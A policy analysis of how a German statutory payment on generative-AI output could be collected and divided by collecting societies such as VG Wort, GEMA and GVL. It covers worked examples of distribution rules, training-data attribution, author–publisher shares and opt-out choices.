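Bitkom argues that the supervisory authority mostly acts after complaints, when a tariff is already in force. It also accuses the collecting societies of keeping their calculations largely hidden and inventing justifications once a dispute starts. Bitkom wants them to disclose the basis of a tariff while they are drawing it up, and to wait until the start of the quarter after next before applying it. The authority could use that time to suspend a tariff that is obviously too high.

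The patent office, the Federal Cartel Office and a Bavarian district government supervise VG Wort. The patent office can also supervise ZPÜ, to the extent that the law treats it as a dependent body of the societies. Auditors check VG Wort's annual accounts in full but give the financial details in its transparency report a lighter review, mainly by questioning staff and checking that the figures are plausible.

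These controls show where the money went and what it cost to manage, but not whether 30 percent of an AI provider's revenue is a fair price, so they don't address Bitkom's main complaint. Early disclosure would be particularly useful for AI, because outsiders could not otherwise tell how the societies had valued output that copies no particular work.

Not all payers share Bitkom's view of the present system. BDKV (2026), the association of German concert promoters, says GEMA's tariffs, supervision by the patent office and the arbitration procedure protect users. It is more worried about independent rights managers, commercial firms that largely escape these controls. The association says these firms sometimes charge more than GEMA without guaranteeing that they hold all the necessary rights. Reserving the output payment for collecting societies would prevent such firms from claiming it directly.

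## How would the money be divided among rights holders?

Collecting societies divide levy money in two stages. First they split it among themselves, according to how much people copy each type of work. Then each society divides its share among the people and companies it represents, under its distribution plan. An output payment would probably go through the same two stages.

The provider in the worked example owes 10 million euros. If the societies keep 10 percent for their costs, they have 9 million euros to divide.

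### How nine societies share the private-copying levy

ZPÜ, the joint levy office, calculates each society's share in three steps:

1. **Counting copies.** The numbers come from surveys. In 2018, more than 16,000 people answered questions about copying with 19 products.
2. **Weighting them.** A copied song is not worth as much as a copied feature film. ZPÜ multiplies the number of copies by the average playing time, which it sets at 3.5 minutes for a song and 120 minutes for a film, and then by a value factor for each minute. Texts and pictures have no playing time, so they count by number, with a value factor of their own.
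3. **Splitting each type of work.** The money for music, for example, goes half to GEMA for composers and lyricists and half to GVL for performers, labels and event organisers.

ZPÜ bases the value factor, which no survey can supply, on production costs, losses from copying, cultural judgements and the number of people who contribute to a work. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these, and the nine societies that vote on the plan also receive the money.

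The results differ greatly between devices:

| Society | Share of phone levy | Share of PC levy |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| GEMA | 32.5% | 21.6% |
| VG Bild-Kunst | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| VG Wort | 10.4% | 21.7% |
| The other five | 9.1% | 18.9% |

Of the 6.25 euros on a new smartphone, VG Wort therefore gets 65 cents before costs, and GEMA and GVL together get about 4.31 euros. People use phones heavily for sound. GEMA's *ZPÜ Nutzungsstudie 2021* (2023) estimates that the owner of a private phone copies about 475 hours of audio and 160 hours of video over the phone's lifetime.

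The split between two types of work can change while their combined share stays the same. An older English version of the plan, which ZPÜ published for the same period, gave VG Wort 14.5 percent of the phone levy and VG Bild-Kunst 7.5 percent. Their combined share is 22 percent in both versions. Phones brought in 77.0 million euros in 2025, so the new split moves about 3.2 million euros a year from writers to photographers and other visual artists. For PCs, the change favours writers.

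### Library loans and circulation: VG Wort

In the second stage, VG Wort must decide which writers get the money for copied texts without knowing whose texts people copied. Its *Verteilungsplan* (2026), which applies to payments from 2028, uses a different proxy for copying for each kind of text.

For novels and children's books, VG Wort uses library lending as a proxy. It surveys loans in public libraries and pays the same sum to every author whose books appear in the survey, regardless of how many books or loans there were. This favours authors with few readers, as long as a public library stocks them. A writer who publishes only e-books through an online shop, and whose work no library lends, receives nothing.

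For printed newspapers and magazines, VG Wort multiplies points for circulation by points for the amount a journalist has written. The journalist must have published at least 10,000 characters in the paper during the year, and articles under 900 characters do not count. Suppose three journalists report their work:

| Journalist | Circulation | Characters in the year | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 150,000 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
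| B | 40,000 | 450,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| C | 550,000 | 150,000 | 15 × 1 = 15 |

Basing payments on how many copies of a text readers bought assumes that more readers make more photocopies. It favours people who write for large national papers. Journalist C gets five times as much as journalist A for the same amount of writing.

Academic and specialist books usually qualify if enough research libraries hold them. The payment depends only slightly on length, since a book of more than 1,100 pages earns about twice as much as one of 60 pages. A single payment settles all past and future claims for the book.

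Payments for online texts come closest to reflecting actual use. VG Wort makes one payment based on how often people open a text and another based on how widely the text is available. For the first, the author or publisher builds an invisible counter into the web page. This payment can recur, unlike the one for an academic book. It favours popular sites and people who know how to install the counter. But the counter measures reading rather than copying, since a visitor who opens an article may neither save nor print it.

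### Airtime: GVL

GVL uses radio and television broadcasts as a stand-in for data on private copying. Under its *Verteilungspläne ab 2021* (2024), three quarters of the performers' money for private copies of audio goes to commercially released recordings. GVL divides this share among the recordings according to how many minutes selected stations played each one, and then among the performers on each recording according to their contribution. The other quarter goes to performers in the stations' own productions, such as radio plays and studio concerts.

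GVL gives slightly less weight to heavy airplay. It counts a recording's first 30,000 minutes in full, the next 30,000 at 90 percent, and so on down to 40 percent for minutes above 180,000. A hit with 100,000 minutes still counts as 88,000, so the reduction does little for less popular artists.

Airtime was a reasonable guide when people taped songs off the radio, but a poorer one now that they save music from many other sources. In *Direktlizenzierung vs. Direktvergütung*, VUT, the association of independent music companies, says public stations play about 10,000 titles and private stations about 2,000. It argues that most performers therefore get nothing from GVL, and that even successful artists in genres such as metal do not bother to join.

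VUT wrote this to oppose a different payment, for streaming, which would also go through GVL, and its members would rather license their recordings themselves. But GVL's rules support VUT's main point. GVL sets aside money for recordings with fewer than 200 minutes of airtime, but that money is 0.3 percent of the income from public performance and includes nothing from private copying. A band that no selected station plays therefore gets no levy money for its recordings, however many fans copy them.

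VUT also doubts that GVL will change the rule. It says that three major labels and their association hold more than 60 percent of the votes among producers, and that representatives of classical and orchestral musicians hold more than 60 percent among performers. VUT complains that a Berlin appeal court justified the labels' majority by their 70 percent share of the payouts, which itself results from the airtime rule. The same groups would presumably vote on how GVL divides money from AI providers, so the record companies with the most airtime today could keep their advantage in a payment unrelated to radio.

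### Dividing an AI payment by type of work

For a pure music generator, the first stage is fairly simple. Nearly all the money would go to GEMA and GVL, which would then have to agree on how much the songs and the recordings had each contributed. Dividing the money from a general chatbot is harder, because writers, illustrators and composers all have a claim.

The examiner who samples a chatbot's output to estimate the competing share could also sort the competing items by type. Suppose that, of 100 competing items, 80 are texts, 18 are pictures and 2 are songs. If every item counts the same, texts get 80 percent of the money. If a picture counts as much as 5 texts and a song as much as 15, the sample is worth 200 points:

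| Type of output | Items | Weight | Points | Share of €9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 80 | 1 | 80 | €3.6 million (40%) |
| Pictures | 18 | 5 | 90 | €4.05 million (45%) |
| Songs | 2 | 15 | 30 | €1.35 million (15%) |

These weights are invented, but real ones would affect the split just as much. If a picture counted as 2 texts instead of 5, the writers' share would rise to about 4.9 million euros. ZPÜ's measure, playing time, would not work here because texts and pictures have none. A better basis might be what customers used to pay people for such work, because the payment is meant to respond to competition. Short advertising texts and illustrations both still have a market price.

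The societies would have to agree on the weights among themselves, and raising one society's weight would lower another's. Lawmakers could avoid years of delay by letting an arbitrator set provisional weights. The provider would have no reason to object, because the division does not affect what it owes.

### What could decide each person's share?

The text societies now have 3.6 million euros. If they share it equally among 120,000 people, each gets 30 euros a year.

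Other measures would give very different results. The next table compares three invented writers. The novelist has published one book of 100,000 words and already receives 2,000 euros a year from VG Wort. The journalist has 150 articles totalling 90,000 words and receives 600 euros. The blogger has 40 posts totalling 20,000 words and has never received anything. The assumed totals for all 120,000 people are 6 million works, 12 billion words and 120 million euros of existing income from VG Wort.

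| Measure | Novelist | Journalist | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €30 | €30 | €30 |
| Existing income from the society | €60 | €18 | €0 |
| Number of works | €0.60 | €90 | €24 |
| Number of words | €30 | €27 | €6 |

**Equal shares** are easy to calculate and hard to dispute, and VG Wort's rule for novelists is already close to this. But someone with a single blog post receives as much as someone with forty books, although the books presumably contributed more to the model's training.

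Dividing the money by **existing income** would be just as cheap, because the society could add a percentage to payments it already makes. VG Wort does something similar with unexpected income for past years when it cannot trace the works. But this method would keep every bias in the present rules, including the preference for journalists at large papers. It would also work against the people whom AI hurts most. For example, a copywriter who loses her commissions and publishes less would receive a smaller supplement each year. Using income from the years before generative AI would avoid this, but young writers would then get nothing.

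**The number of works** rewards people who write short texts, and anyone can increase it by cutting a long text into pieces.

The number of words is meant to approximate a work's **share of the training data**. Dividing the money by this share fits the argument that AI companies owe money because they learned from human works. To measure it accurately, the societies would need the provider's records of what it used. Even then, they would have to decide how to count a poem that appears on 500 websites, and whether to count a page of commentary on tax regulations the same as a page of a novel, which may have taught a chatbot more about storytelling.

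The societies could also combine measures. When companies circulate press articles in electronic press reviews, VG Wort shares 20 percent of the income equally among the authors concerned and divides the rest by use. If the societies in the worked example shared 20 percent equally and divided the rest in proportion to existing income, the novelist would get 54 euros, the journalist 20.40 and the blogger 6.

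At 30 euros per person, equal shares are probably the best choice. If a collecting society spent 5 euros per person working out the fairest division, it would use up a sixth of the money. A more refined rule would make sense if the payment were ten times larger.

### Tracing output to the works behind it

Ideally, a society could see which works had influenced an output and pay their authors. Computer scientists call this training data attribution.

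*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for language models whose training data is public. The system finds the longest distinctive passages in a chatbot's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches several trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in about 4.5 seconds per answer. A language model rated the top document's relevance to the conversation at about 1.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

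The method is impressively fast, but the researchers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. It also depends on exact matches, so it would find little of use for a story that repeats nobody's words, which is the kind of output the government wants to charge for.

Other methods estimate influence directly. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) tested one for music generators, in which they adjust a model so that it "unlearns" a piece it has generated and then check which training recordings it handles worse than before. Those recordings probably contributed most to the piece. This could in principle work for a jingle that sounds like no existing song. However, the only conclusive check is to retrain the model without a particular recording and see what changes, which is far too expensive to do for every song in a catalogue.

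Cost and computing time also limit what a society could do with such tools. The provider in the worked example owes half a cent per item, so spending a cent to trace one makes no sense. At 4.5 seconds per item, a single machine would need about 285 years to trace all two billion items, but only about five days to trace a random sample of 100,000. A society could use the sample to tell fairly well whether a model draws more on news reports or on novels, but most individual authors would never appear in it. Attribution is therefore more promising for the first stage, the division between types of work, than for the second.

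At least one society, STIM, the Swedish society for composers and music publishers, uses software to link generated music to the works behind it. The AI licence it introduced in September 2025 relies on Sureel's software for this. STIM can make the tracing a condition because its customers sign a contract. Under a statutory payment there would be no such contract, so lawmakers would have to require the provider to open its model and training data to the tracing company. In Germany, ZPÜ, VG Wort and GVL still divide levy money based on surveys, loans, circulation and airtime.

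### Authors against publishers

The 30-euro figure is based on the assumption that nobody else has a claim on the writers' money. Publishers will certainly claim some of it, and a long dispute over the levy shows how much trouble an unclear rule can cause.

In Belgium, publishers used to receive half of the levy on copying machines. Hewlett-Packard, which sold printers there, disputed what it owed to the collecting society Reprobel. In Hewlett-Packard Belgium v Reprobel (C-572/13, 2015), the EU Court of Justice held that publishers do not hold the reproduction right for which the levy compensates. A state therefore could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring them to let the authors benefit from it.

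VG Wort had also been paying publishers a fixed share, as much as half for academic books. Martin Vogel, an academic author, sued, and on 21 April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort had no right to pay publishers this share. VG Wort then had to reclaim several years of payments from publishers, which was a serious burden for small ones. Under its present plan, if a court finds part of the plan void, VG Wort can estimate what it owes, deduct overpayments from future payments, or waive them.

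The 2019 copyright directive allowed member states to give publishers a share again, and Germany did so in June 2021. A publisher now takes part if the author has granted it rights in the work. Authors are entitled to at least two thirds, unless the collecting society decides otherwise. VG Wort applies these shares:

| Source of income | Authors | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Levy: fiction and children's books | 70% | 30% |
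| Levy: printed newspapers and magazines | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Levy: academic and other non-fiction books | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Licence for AI use inside companies: academic works | 25% | 75% |
| Licence for AI use inside companies: other works | 70% | 30% |

The shares apply even if the publishing contract sets different ones. An author who has kept the relevant rights receives all the levy money for the work. The split for academic books expires at the end of 2030, so authors and publishers will have to renegotiate it before an EU-wide output payment is likely to exist.

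An academic author's share would depend on whether the new payment counts as a statutory claim or as licence income. On 30 euros for an academic text, the author would keep 20 euros under the levy rule and 7.50 euros under the rule for AI licences. An output payment would be a statutory claim, so the levy rule seems to fit. But the 2021 law covers payments for uses that copyright exceptions allow, and it is doubtful whether a system that generates an original story uses anyone's work. Lawmakers should therefore set the publishers' share in the new law, because otherwise an author will probably take VG Wort to court again.

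If authors receive 70 percent of the 3.6 million euros, publishers would get the remaining 1.08 million. If the 120,000 people in the example are all authors, each would receive 21 euros instead of 30.

Publishers have a reasonable case for a share, since they pay editors and take the risk that a book will not sell. AI-generated books also compete with theirs. Their case is weaker for a text that an author put on her own website. VG Wort's rule already reflects this by giving publishers nothing for works in which they hold no rights.

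### People who belong to no society

VG Wort pays only people who have signed a contract with it, normally from the year they sign. For most kinds of text, they also have to report each work, usually within about three years of publication. Many people whose texts an AI company has copied have neither signed a contract nor reported their works.

VG Wort keeps some money for rights holders who sign up late. If it can link income to a particular work but cannot find the rights holder, it publishes the title and name, as far as it has them, and waits three years. A rights holder who signs a contract with VG Wort during this time still gets paid. After that, VG Wort can put up to half of the money towards purposes set out in its statutes and divides the rest among the people it already represents.

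This rule would not help with an output payment, because it applies only to income that VG Wort can assign to a particular work and use. A flat payment for output without recognisable sources cannot be assigned in that way. Unless lawmakers or the society created a new reserve, the other rights holders would already have shared out the money by the time a blogger joined two years late.

The societies would have to estimate the size of any reserve. If they assumed that half of the eligible texts came from non-members, they would hold back 1.8 million euros and pay the 120,000 members 15 euros each. After three years they could pay out whatever nobody had claimed. GVL similarly estimates what it owes to performers who have not yet reported their part in a recording, keeps the money for three years, and then releases it.

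Including everyone from the start would be worse. If everyone who has not opted out qualifies, the number could easily reach 10 million in Germany, not counting authors abroad who may have a right to equal treatment. With 10 million recipients, each would get 36 cents. VG Wort does not pay out sums that stay below 10 euros in total for three years, and the minimum is 50 euros for people outside the European payments area who have no account within it. A blogger with no other income from VG Wort would therefore never receive the 36 cents. The money would go to people above the minimum, mostly established writers.

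Under almost any rule, most of the money will in practice go to members of collecting societies. The 2026 version of Senftleben's model at least makes this explicit by paying members. It would be defensible if joining were free and easy and if lawmakers required AI providers or website hosts to tell people about the payment. Otherwise, professional writers would collect money for texts by people who do not know the payment exists.

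### Pensions, hardship and grants

Part of the income does not go to individual rights holders. Under Section 32 of the VGG, the act on collecting societies, societies should support culturally important works and set up welfare schemes for the people they represent. GVL can set aside up to 5 percent of its distributable income for cultural, political and social purposes in the arts.

VG Wort set aside 3.6 million euros in 2025, or 2.4 percent of its income. About 2.9 million went to a pension scheme for authors, which receives between 35 and 50 percent of the library lending royalty after a 10 percent deduction for costs. The other 0.7 million went to a fund for writers in hardship. The statutes allow that fund to receive up to 10 percent of VG Wort's income, but it got less than half a percent.

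VG Wort also has a fund that supports academic publishing. It has suspended all payments to the fund because an academic author is challenging those it made from 2016 to 2019. A single member who would rather receive the money can therefore take a deduction to court, even if most members consider it harmless.

A 5 percent deduction would take 450,000 euros out of the 9 million in the worked example. If no publisher took a share, each of the 120,000 writers would get 28.50 euros instead of 30, a difference few would notice. The deduction would pay for 90 grants of 5,000 euros to people who have lost most of their work to AI.

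A moderate deduction for grants fits both aims of the payment better than a much larger one. The writers' whole 3.6 million euros could fund 720 grants of 5,000 euros, and a translator who can no longer find work might well prefer a one-in-ten chance of a grant to a guaranteed 30 euros. But if the money belongs to the people whose works the developers used, as Staats argues, a society could not simply redirect most of it. The societies could set the deduction at 10 or 20 percent for this income alone, as long as their members agreed and they respected the limits on deductions from money owed to foreign societies.

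### AI-made works in the registers

Some of the money could go to people who register texts that a chatbot wrote. VG Wort pays only for works that copyright protects, which excludes texts without any human creative contribution. But Staats reported in March 2025 that no software could reliably tell such texts from human ones. Proof that someone had used AI would not be enough to exclude a text, because many writers and translators use it as a tool and still produce a work of their own.

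VG Wort therefore asks people who report a text to confirm that it was not generated entirely by AI. It can also demand evidence and a copy of the work. This deters honest people who are unsure of the rules, but someone willing to lie runs little risk because nobody can prove how a text was written.

How much such a person could gain depends on the measure. If the societies paid 60 cents per work, as in the table above, 10,000 generated blog posts would bring in 6,000 euros, or 200 times an equal share. That money would come from the human authors whom the payment is meant to compensate for competition from AI. Paying by the word would have the same weakness, since the posts would still earn 1,500 euros at 500 words each.

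The societies could count only works published before a certain date, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That would keep out nearly all generated texts, but it would exclude every writer who started later, a group that would grow each year. A cap on the number of works per person would be milder. Equal shares remove most of the incentive to generate texts in bulk, since more texts don't increase a person's share. To collect more than one share, a cheat would need several contracts with VG Wort in different names, each with a matching bank account, and would earn 30 euros a year from each.

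## Who would gain by refusing and negotiating alone?

At 30 euros a year, the writers in the worked example would lose little by refusing free training and looking for a licence instead. Cornelißen describes the choice as one between a share of a flat sum and the hope of an individual deal. Most people would not get such a deal. In January 2026 Staats knew of only isolated licences between individual rights holders and AI providers. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026) quotes Hubig as saying in November 2025 that if the licence market did not pick up noticeably, lawmakers would have to discuss changing the law.

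### What four rights holders could expect

The major record labels have the best prospects. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno a month later. Both labels had a lot to bargain with because of their lawsuits and enormous catalogues. The announcements gave no prices but described other terms. Udio would keep generated songs on its own platform. Suno would stop users of its free version from downloading songs and limit downloads for paying customers, and Warner's artists could decide whether Suno may use their voices. A share of a common payment would not give a label that kind of control.

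A large newspaper group could also do well by negotiating alone. Amazon agreed in May 2025 to pay the New York Times for the right to train models on its articles and to show summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa. The Wall Street Journal put the price at 20 to 25 million dollars a year, about twice what the provider in the worked example would owe for texts, pictures and songs together. Newspapers have new articles to sell every day, and Senftleben points out that models need fresh works to reflect current events. A regional paper in Lower Saxony has new articles too, but it may never get an offer because an AI company can answer most people's questions without them.

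The closest public price for a midlist novelist, whose books sell steadily but modestly, is a HarperCollins offer from late 2024. The publisher offered some authors 2,500 dollars per book for a three-year training licence and kept the same amount itself. The offer covered selected non-fiction, so it is only a rough guide to what a novel might earn. A novelist who refuses free training gives up 90 euros over three years. If a dollar is worth about a euro, she gains on average if her chance of such an offer is better than about 1 in 28.

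HarperCollins negotiated for a whole list of books, but a novelist negotiating for one book would probably spend more than 90 euros on a lawyer before anyone had named a price. If the shared payment were ten times larger, she would gain by refusing it only if she had a better than one-in-three chance of an offer.

Anthropic's 2025 US settlement came to about 3,000 dollars per book, but it compensated rights holders for pirated copies, so it is weak evidence of the price of a licence. It also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, which excluded many German novels.

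Photographers would gain the least. In 2024 Reuters reported that Freepik, a picture agency, had licensed most of its archive to two technology companies for 2 to 4 cents per picture. At 4 cents, a photographer would need to license 750 pictures to earn 30 dollars, before the agency's commission. If the shared payment gave each photographer 30 euros, most would do better to take it. Someone who has spent twenty years photographing rare beetles might be an exception, because developers of specialised systems cannot easily find such pictures elsewhere.

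Some rights holders would refuse at any price. Staats mentions some who have their own AI businesses and others who reject AI on principle, and he thinks the law should respect both. But a refusal protects them only as far as it can be enforced. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*, a justice ministry spokesman left open how the government would enforce its plans against Chinese providers and referred to the coming consultations at EU level.

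### What happens to the money when people leave

The value of staying also depends on what happens to the common payment when others refuse. The table starts with 120,000 writers sharing the 3.6 million euros for texts equally.

| Who leaves | What happens to the pool | Pool | Each remaining writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Unchanged | €3.6 million | €30 |
| 60,000 writers | Stays fixed | €3.6 million | €60 |
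| 60,000 writers | Shrinks with the number of writers | €1.8 million | €30 |
| 60,000 writers | Shrinks, but by no more than a quarter | €2.7 million | €45 |
| 1,200 writers whose works make up half the value | Shrinks with the value of the works | €1.8 million | €15 |

A fixed pool discourages a mass exit because each departure leaves more money for those who stay. A writer who expects to earn 50 euros a year from an individual licence would leave while the common payment is 30 euros, but would stay once enough others had left to raise it to 60. The effect could be large in music. VUT's account of a Berlin judgment suggests that the major labels take 70 percent of GVL's payments to labels. If so, their departure would more than triple the money for the remaining labels.

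The provider would dislike a fixed pool, because it would pay the same amount for fewer works and then pay again to license the works of those who had left. So it would have good reason to lobby against easy opt-outs. But a fixed pool fits the government's reason for charging, because a generated story competes with novelists just as much when half of them have refused to allow training.

If the pool shrinks as writers leave, those who stay neither gain nor lose, and the provider can spend what it saves on licences. But because a trained model would keep what it had learned from authors' works, a provider that has finished training could save money by encouraging authors to refuse, and could present this as concern for their rights.

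Counting people is also crude, because the pool would shrink as much if 1,000 hobby bloggers left as if 1,000 successful novelists did. A pool that shrinks with the value of the works avoids this but creates another problem, shown in the last row. Under equal shares, writers with the most valuable works have the strongest reason to leave. Each departure then lowers the payment for the rest, so more people leave.

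Combining a fixed pool with a limited deduction for the provider's licence fees is probably the best compromise.

### GEMA's opt-out for its whole repertoire

Most songwriters would not start with a free choice, because GEMA's opt-out covers its entire repertoire and could cost them their share.

A collecting society such as GEMA could still be better off negotiating alone. Suppose a music generator earns 10 million euros in Germany. A 5 percent output payment would be 500,000 euros, and if GEMA and GVL split it equally, GEMA would receive 250,000. GEMA is asking for 30 percent under its own AI licence, which would bring it 3 million. Even if it had to accept 5 percent, it would receive the full 500,000, because the licence covers only its own repertoire and the fee would not be split with GVL.

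But this comparison assumes that the provider signs, which Suno refused to do. The Munich judgment strengthens GEMA's position somewhat, but a statutory payment would not require the provider's signature. As another remedy, Staats suggests considering a requirement that AI developers sign licence contracts. Such a requirement would help the societies more than almost any change to their tariffs.

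It is unclear whether people who refuse could still negotiate together. Schwarzkopp writes of "individual" licence agreements, but a songwriter who refuses free training would presumably want GEMA to negotiate for her. If lawmakers allowed only individual deals, refusing would be an option mainly for Universal and Warner.

If GEMA let each member decide whether to keep the opt-out, many would never fill in the form, so GEMA's default would apply to them. A default of refusal would protect the licensing business but leave these members without a share, while a default of free training would give them a share but leave the licensing business unprotected. GEMA should probably publish what it has earned from AI licences and then let its members vote on the default.

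Songs with several writers also complicate refusal. "Big in Japan" has three, and a developer cannot train on the song while leaving out one writer's part. The safest rule would be that one writer's refusal keeps the song out of training, but the other two should not lose their whole share because of it. A society could pay every member who has given their own permission for training, even if a co-writer has blocked some of that member's songs.

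### When author and publisher disagree

Staats wants authors and other rights holders to choose whether to license individually, through a society or not at all. He does not say whose choice should prevail when they disagree. Under current law the publisher often decides whether to opt out, and its interests may differ from the author's.

A publisher can gain by refusing the common payment and selling its own licence, even when it and its journalists together receive less. If a newspaper journalist's work generated 30 euros a year from the common payment, VG Wort's levy rule for newspapers would give her 24.75 euros and the publisher 5.25. If the publisher instead sold a training licence for 10 euros per journalist and kept the money, it would nearly double its income from her work. The journalist would get nothing, and the two of them together would have 20 euros less.

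Film-makers face this problem more often than most, because special provisions in German copyright law make it easier for producers to acquire the rights in a film. BFS's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie* (2026), a joint statement by film authors' associations, cites these provisions as the reason film authors need a direct claim to payment for AI uses alongside licences. With such a claim, a producer's licence would not end the editor's or director's income.

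Lawmakers could extend this solution to every field, so that when a publisher licenses a work to an AI company, the author keeps a claim to part of the fee and cannot sign that claim away. Whether she could also forbid the training is a separate question, for which VG Bild-Kunst's requirement that each member agree to the transfer of AI training rights is a useful model. A veto over old contracts would be harder to grant, since a publisher may already have promised the rights to someone else.

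### Changing one's mind

An opt-out made after a model has been trained on a work can affect only future training. Initiative Urheberrecht stresses that nobody can recall or "untrain" existing models, or the other models and products that companies have built from them.

Suppose a novelist allows free training in 2030, and a provider trains a model that year and sells access to it until 2034. The novelist changes her mind in 2032. If only people who currently allow training get a share, she loses two years of payments for a model that still uses her book. It would be fairer to let her keep her share of that model's income and exclude her only from payments for models trained after her refusal.

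Switching from refusal to permission is open to abuse, because an author could refuse while developers collect training data, then switch back in time for the annual payment. A society could prevent this by letting members change their choice only on a fixed date each year, and by paying them only for models trained while they allowed the use of their work.

The Initiative also demands payment for past training, including training before the 2021 reform, and warns that the time limits on these claims are running out. The reports on the government's proposal mention no such payment. A charge on output could still cover future output from old models, but the societies would need to decide how to treat people who did not know they had a choice at the time of training.

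### How a society would record the choice

For each work, the society would need to record who holds the rights, who made the decision, which uses it covers and from what date, not just a "yes" or "no" for each member. It would have to keep old entries, because the choices in force in 2030 would still apply to a model from that year.

The Initiative wants developers to document which pages their software visited, where their data came from and which version of a model they trained on it. An examiner could then compare the dates in these records with the date of a refusal to tell whether the developer had respected it.

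Most books are easy to identify because they have an ISBN. A photograph usually has no such number and may appear on hundreds of websites. The Initiative points out that a rights holder's refusal would have to cover all these copies, although authors typically do not publish their works themselves and so cannot mark them. A register could solve part of this problem by attaching the refusal to the work rather than to a web page. For pictures, it would need software that recognises copies.

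One option in a European Parliament draft report was a register of opt-outs at EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office. Staats is unconvinced, because the more effective the register is, the fewer works the text and data mining exception will cover. His objection would be weaker under the German proposal, since the register would also show who had earned a share of the payment.

### VG Wort's licence for companies

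Some writers already receive money for AI use of their texts without negotiating with an AI provider. VG Wort's general licence for companies also allows internal AI uses. Staff at an insurance company could, for example, have an AI system summarise trade articles for colleagues.

The licence can in principle coexist with an output payment, but the two could conflict. The text and data mining exception also applies to insurance companies. If an author has not opted out, her consent to free training might allow the company to do some of the licensed copying without paying. The licence would then be worth buying mainly for uses beyond mining, such as circulating passages from the articles.

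Lawmakers would also have to say whether an author who takes part in the company licence has "refused" free training. Excluding her from the output payment would make little sense, since she has not stopped anyone from training a public chatbot. Lawmakers could limit the choice to the training of models that providers offer to the public.

Academic publishers would prefer the company licence, which gives them a much larger share than the levy does. If lawmakers split the output payment the same way as the levy, an academic publisher would earn more from 10 euros of licence income than from 20 euros of output payment, while the author would earn much less.

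### The demand for consent first

The Initiative rejects the choice the government offers, insisting that payment cannot replace permission before training. It wants both permission and an output payment based on Staats's model.

On practical grounds, the Initiative argues that an opt-out works only if every author has a way to declare it, software can read it, developers respect it, and someone can check for violations and punish them. It thinks all of these conditions fail today. It adds that most rights holders would opt out if they could, so the law has the rule and the exception the wrong way round.

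The government's plan partly addresses this. It would make opt-outs easier to declare and check, and the payment would give people a reason not to use them. But 30 euros is a weak reason, and an author would still have to opt out to prevent a use she never agreed to.

The Initiative also argues from principle, citing a study that the constitutional lawyer Udo Di Fabio wrote for GEMA, in which he argues that artistic freedom in a market economy depends partly on artists' control over their works. This argument matters most to people who object to AI itself, because no payment would make up for their loss of control, and less to those who would happily accept a fair price.

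The Initiative, which demands permission, reports that an expert group in Denmark has also recommended a return to prior consent and that the Danish culture minister supports this.

The opposing concern is that developers could lose access to the works. Drexl lists easier access for AI developers among the requirements for a fair system, along with payment for every use of AI. Staats cites two proposals that go further. In a book, Pukas would abolish the opt-out for AI training in return for a statutory payment, and in an article, the law professor Franz Hofmann would abolish it without one.

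The strongest argument for access is that developers cannot ask permission from people they cannot find. Under a strict consent rule, they would have to leave out millions of blog posts and forum entries whose writers might not have minded. Large companies could make up for this by buying publishers' catalogues, but a start-up might not have the money. An output payment would let the start-up train first and pay once it had customers.

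The Initiative replies that licences can be flexible and that Europe should not give its works away to companies from outside the EU. Licence fees can depend on revenue, as GEMA's do, which would solve the start-up's lack of cash but not the problem of the unknown blogger. For fields such as journalism, where individual licences are hard to enforce, the Initiative considers extended collective licences. People who do not belong to the society can usually object to these, so the Initiative's plan would also rely on an opt-out in such fields, but the developer would pay before training.
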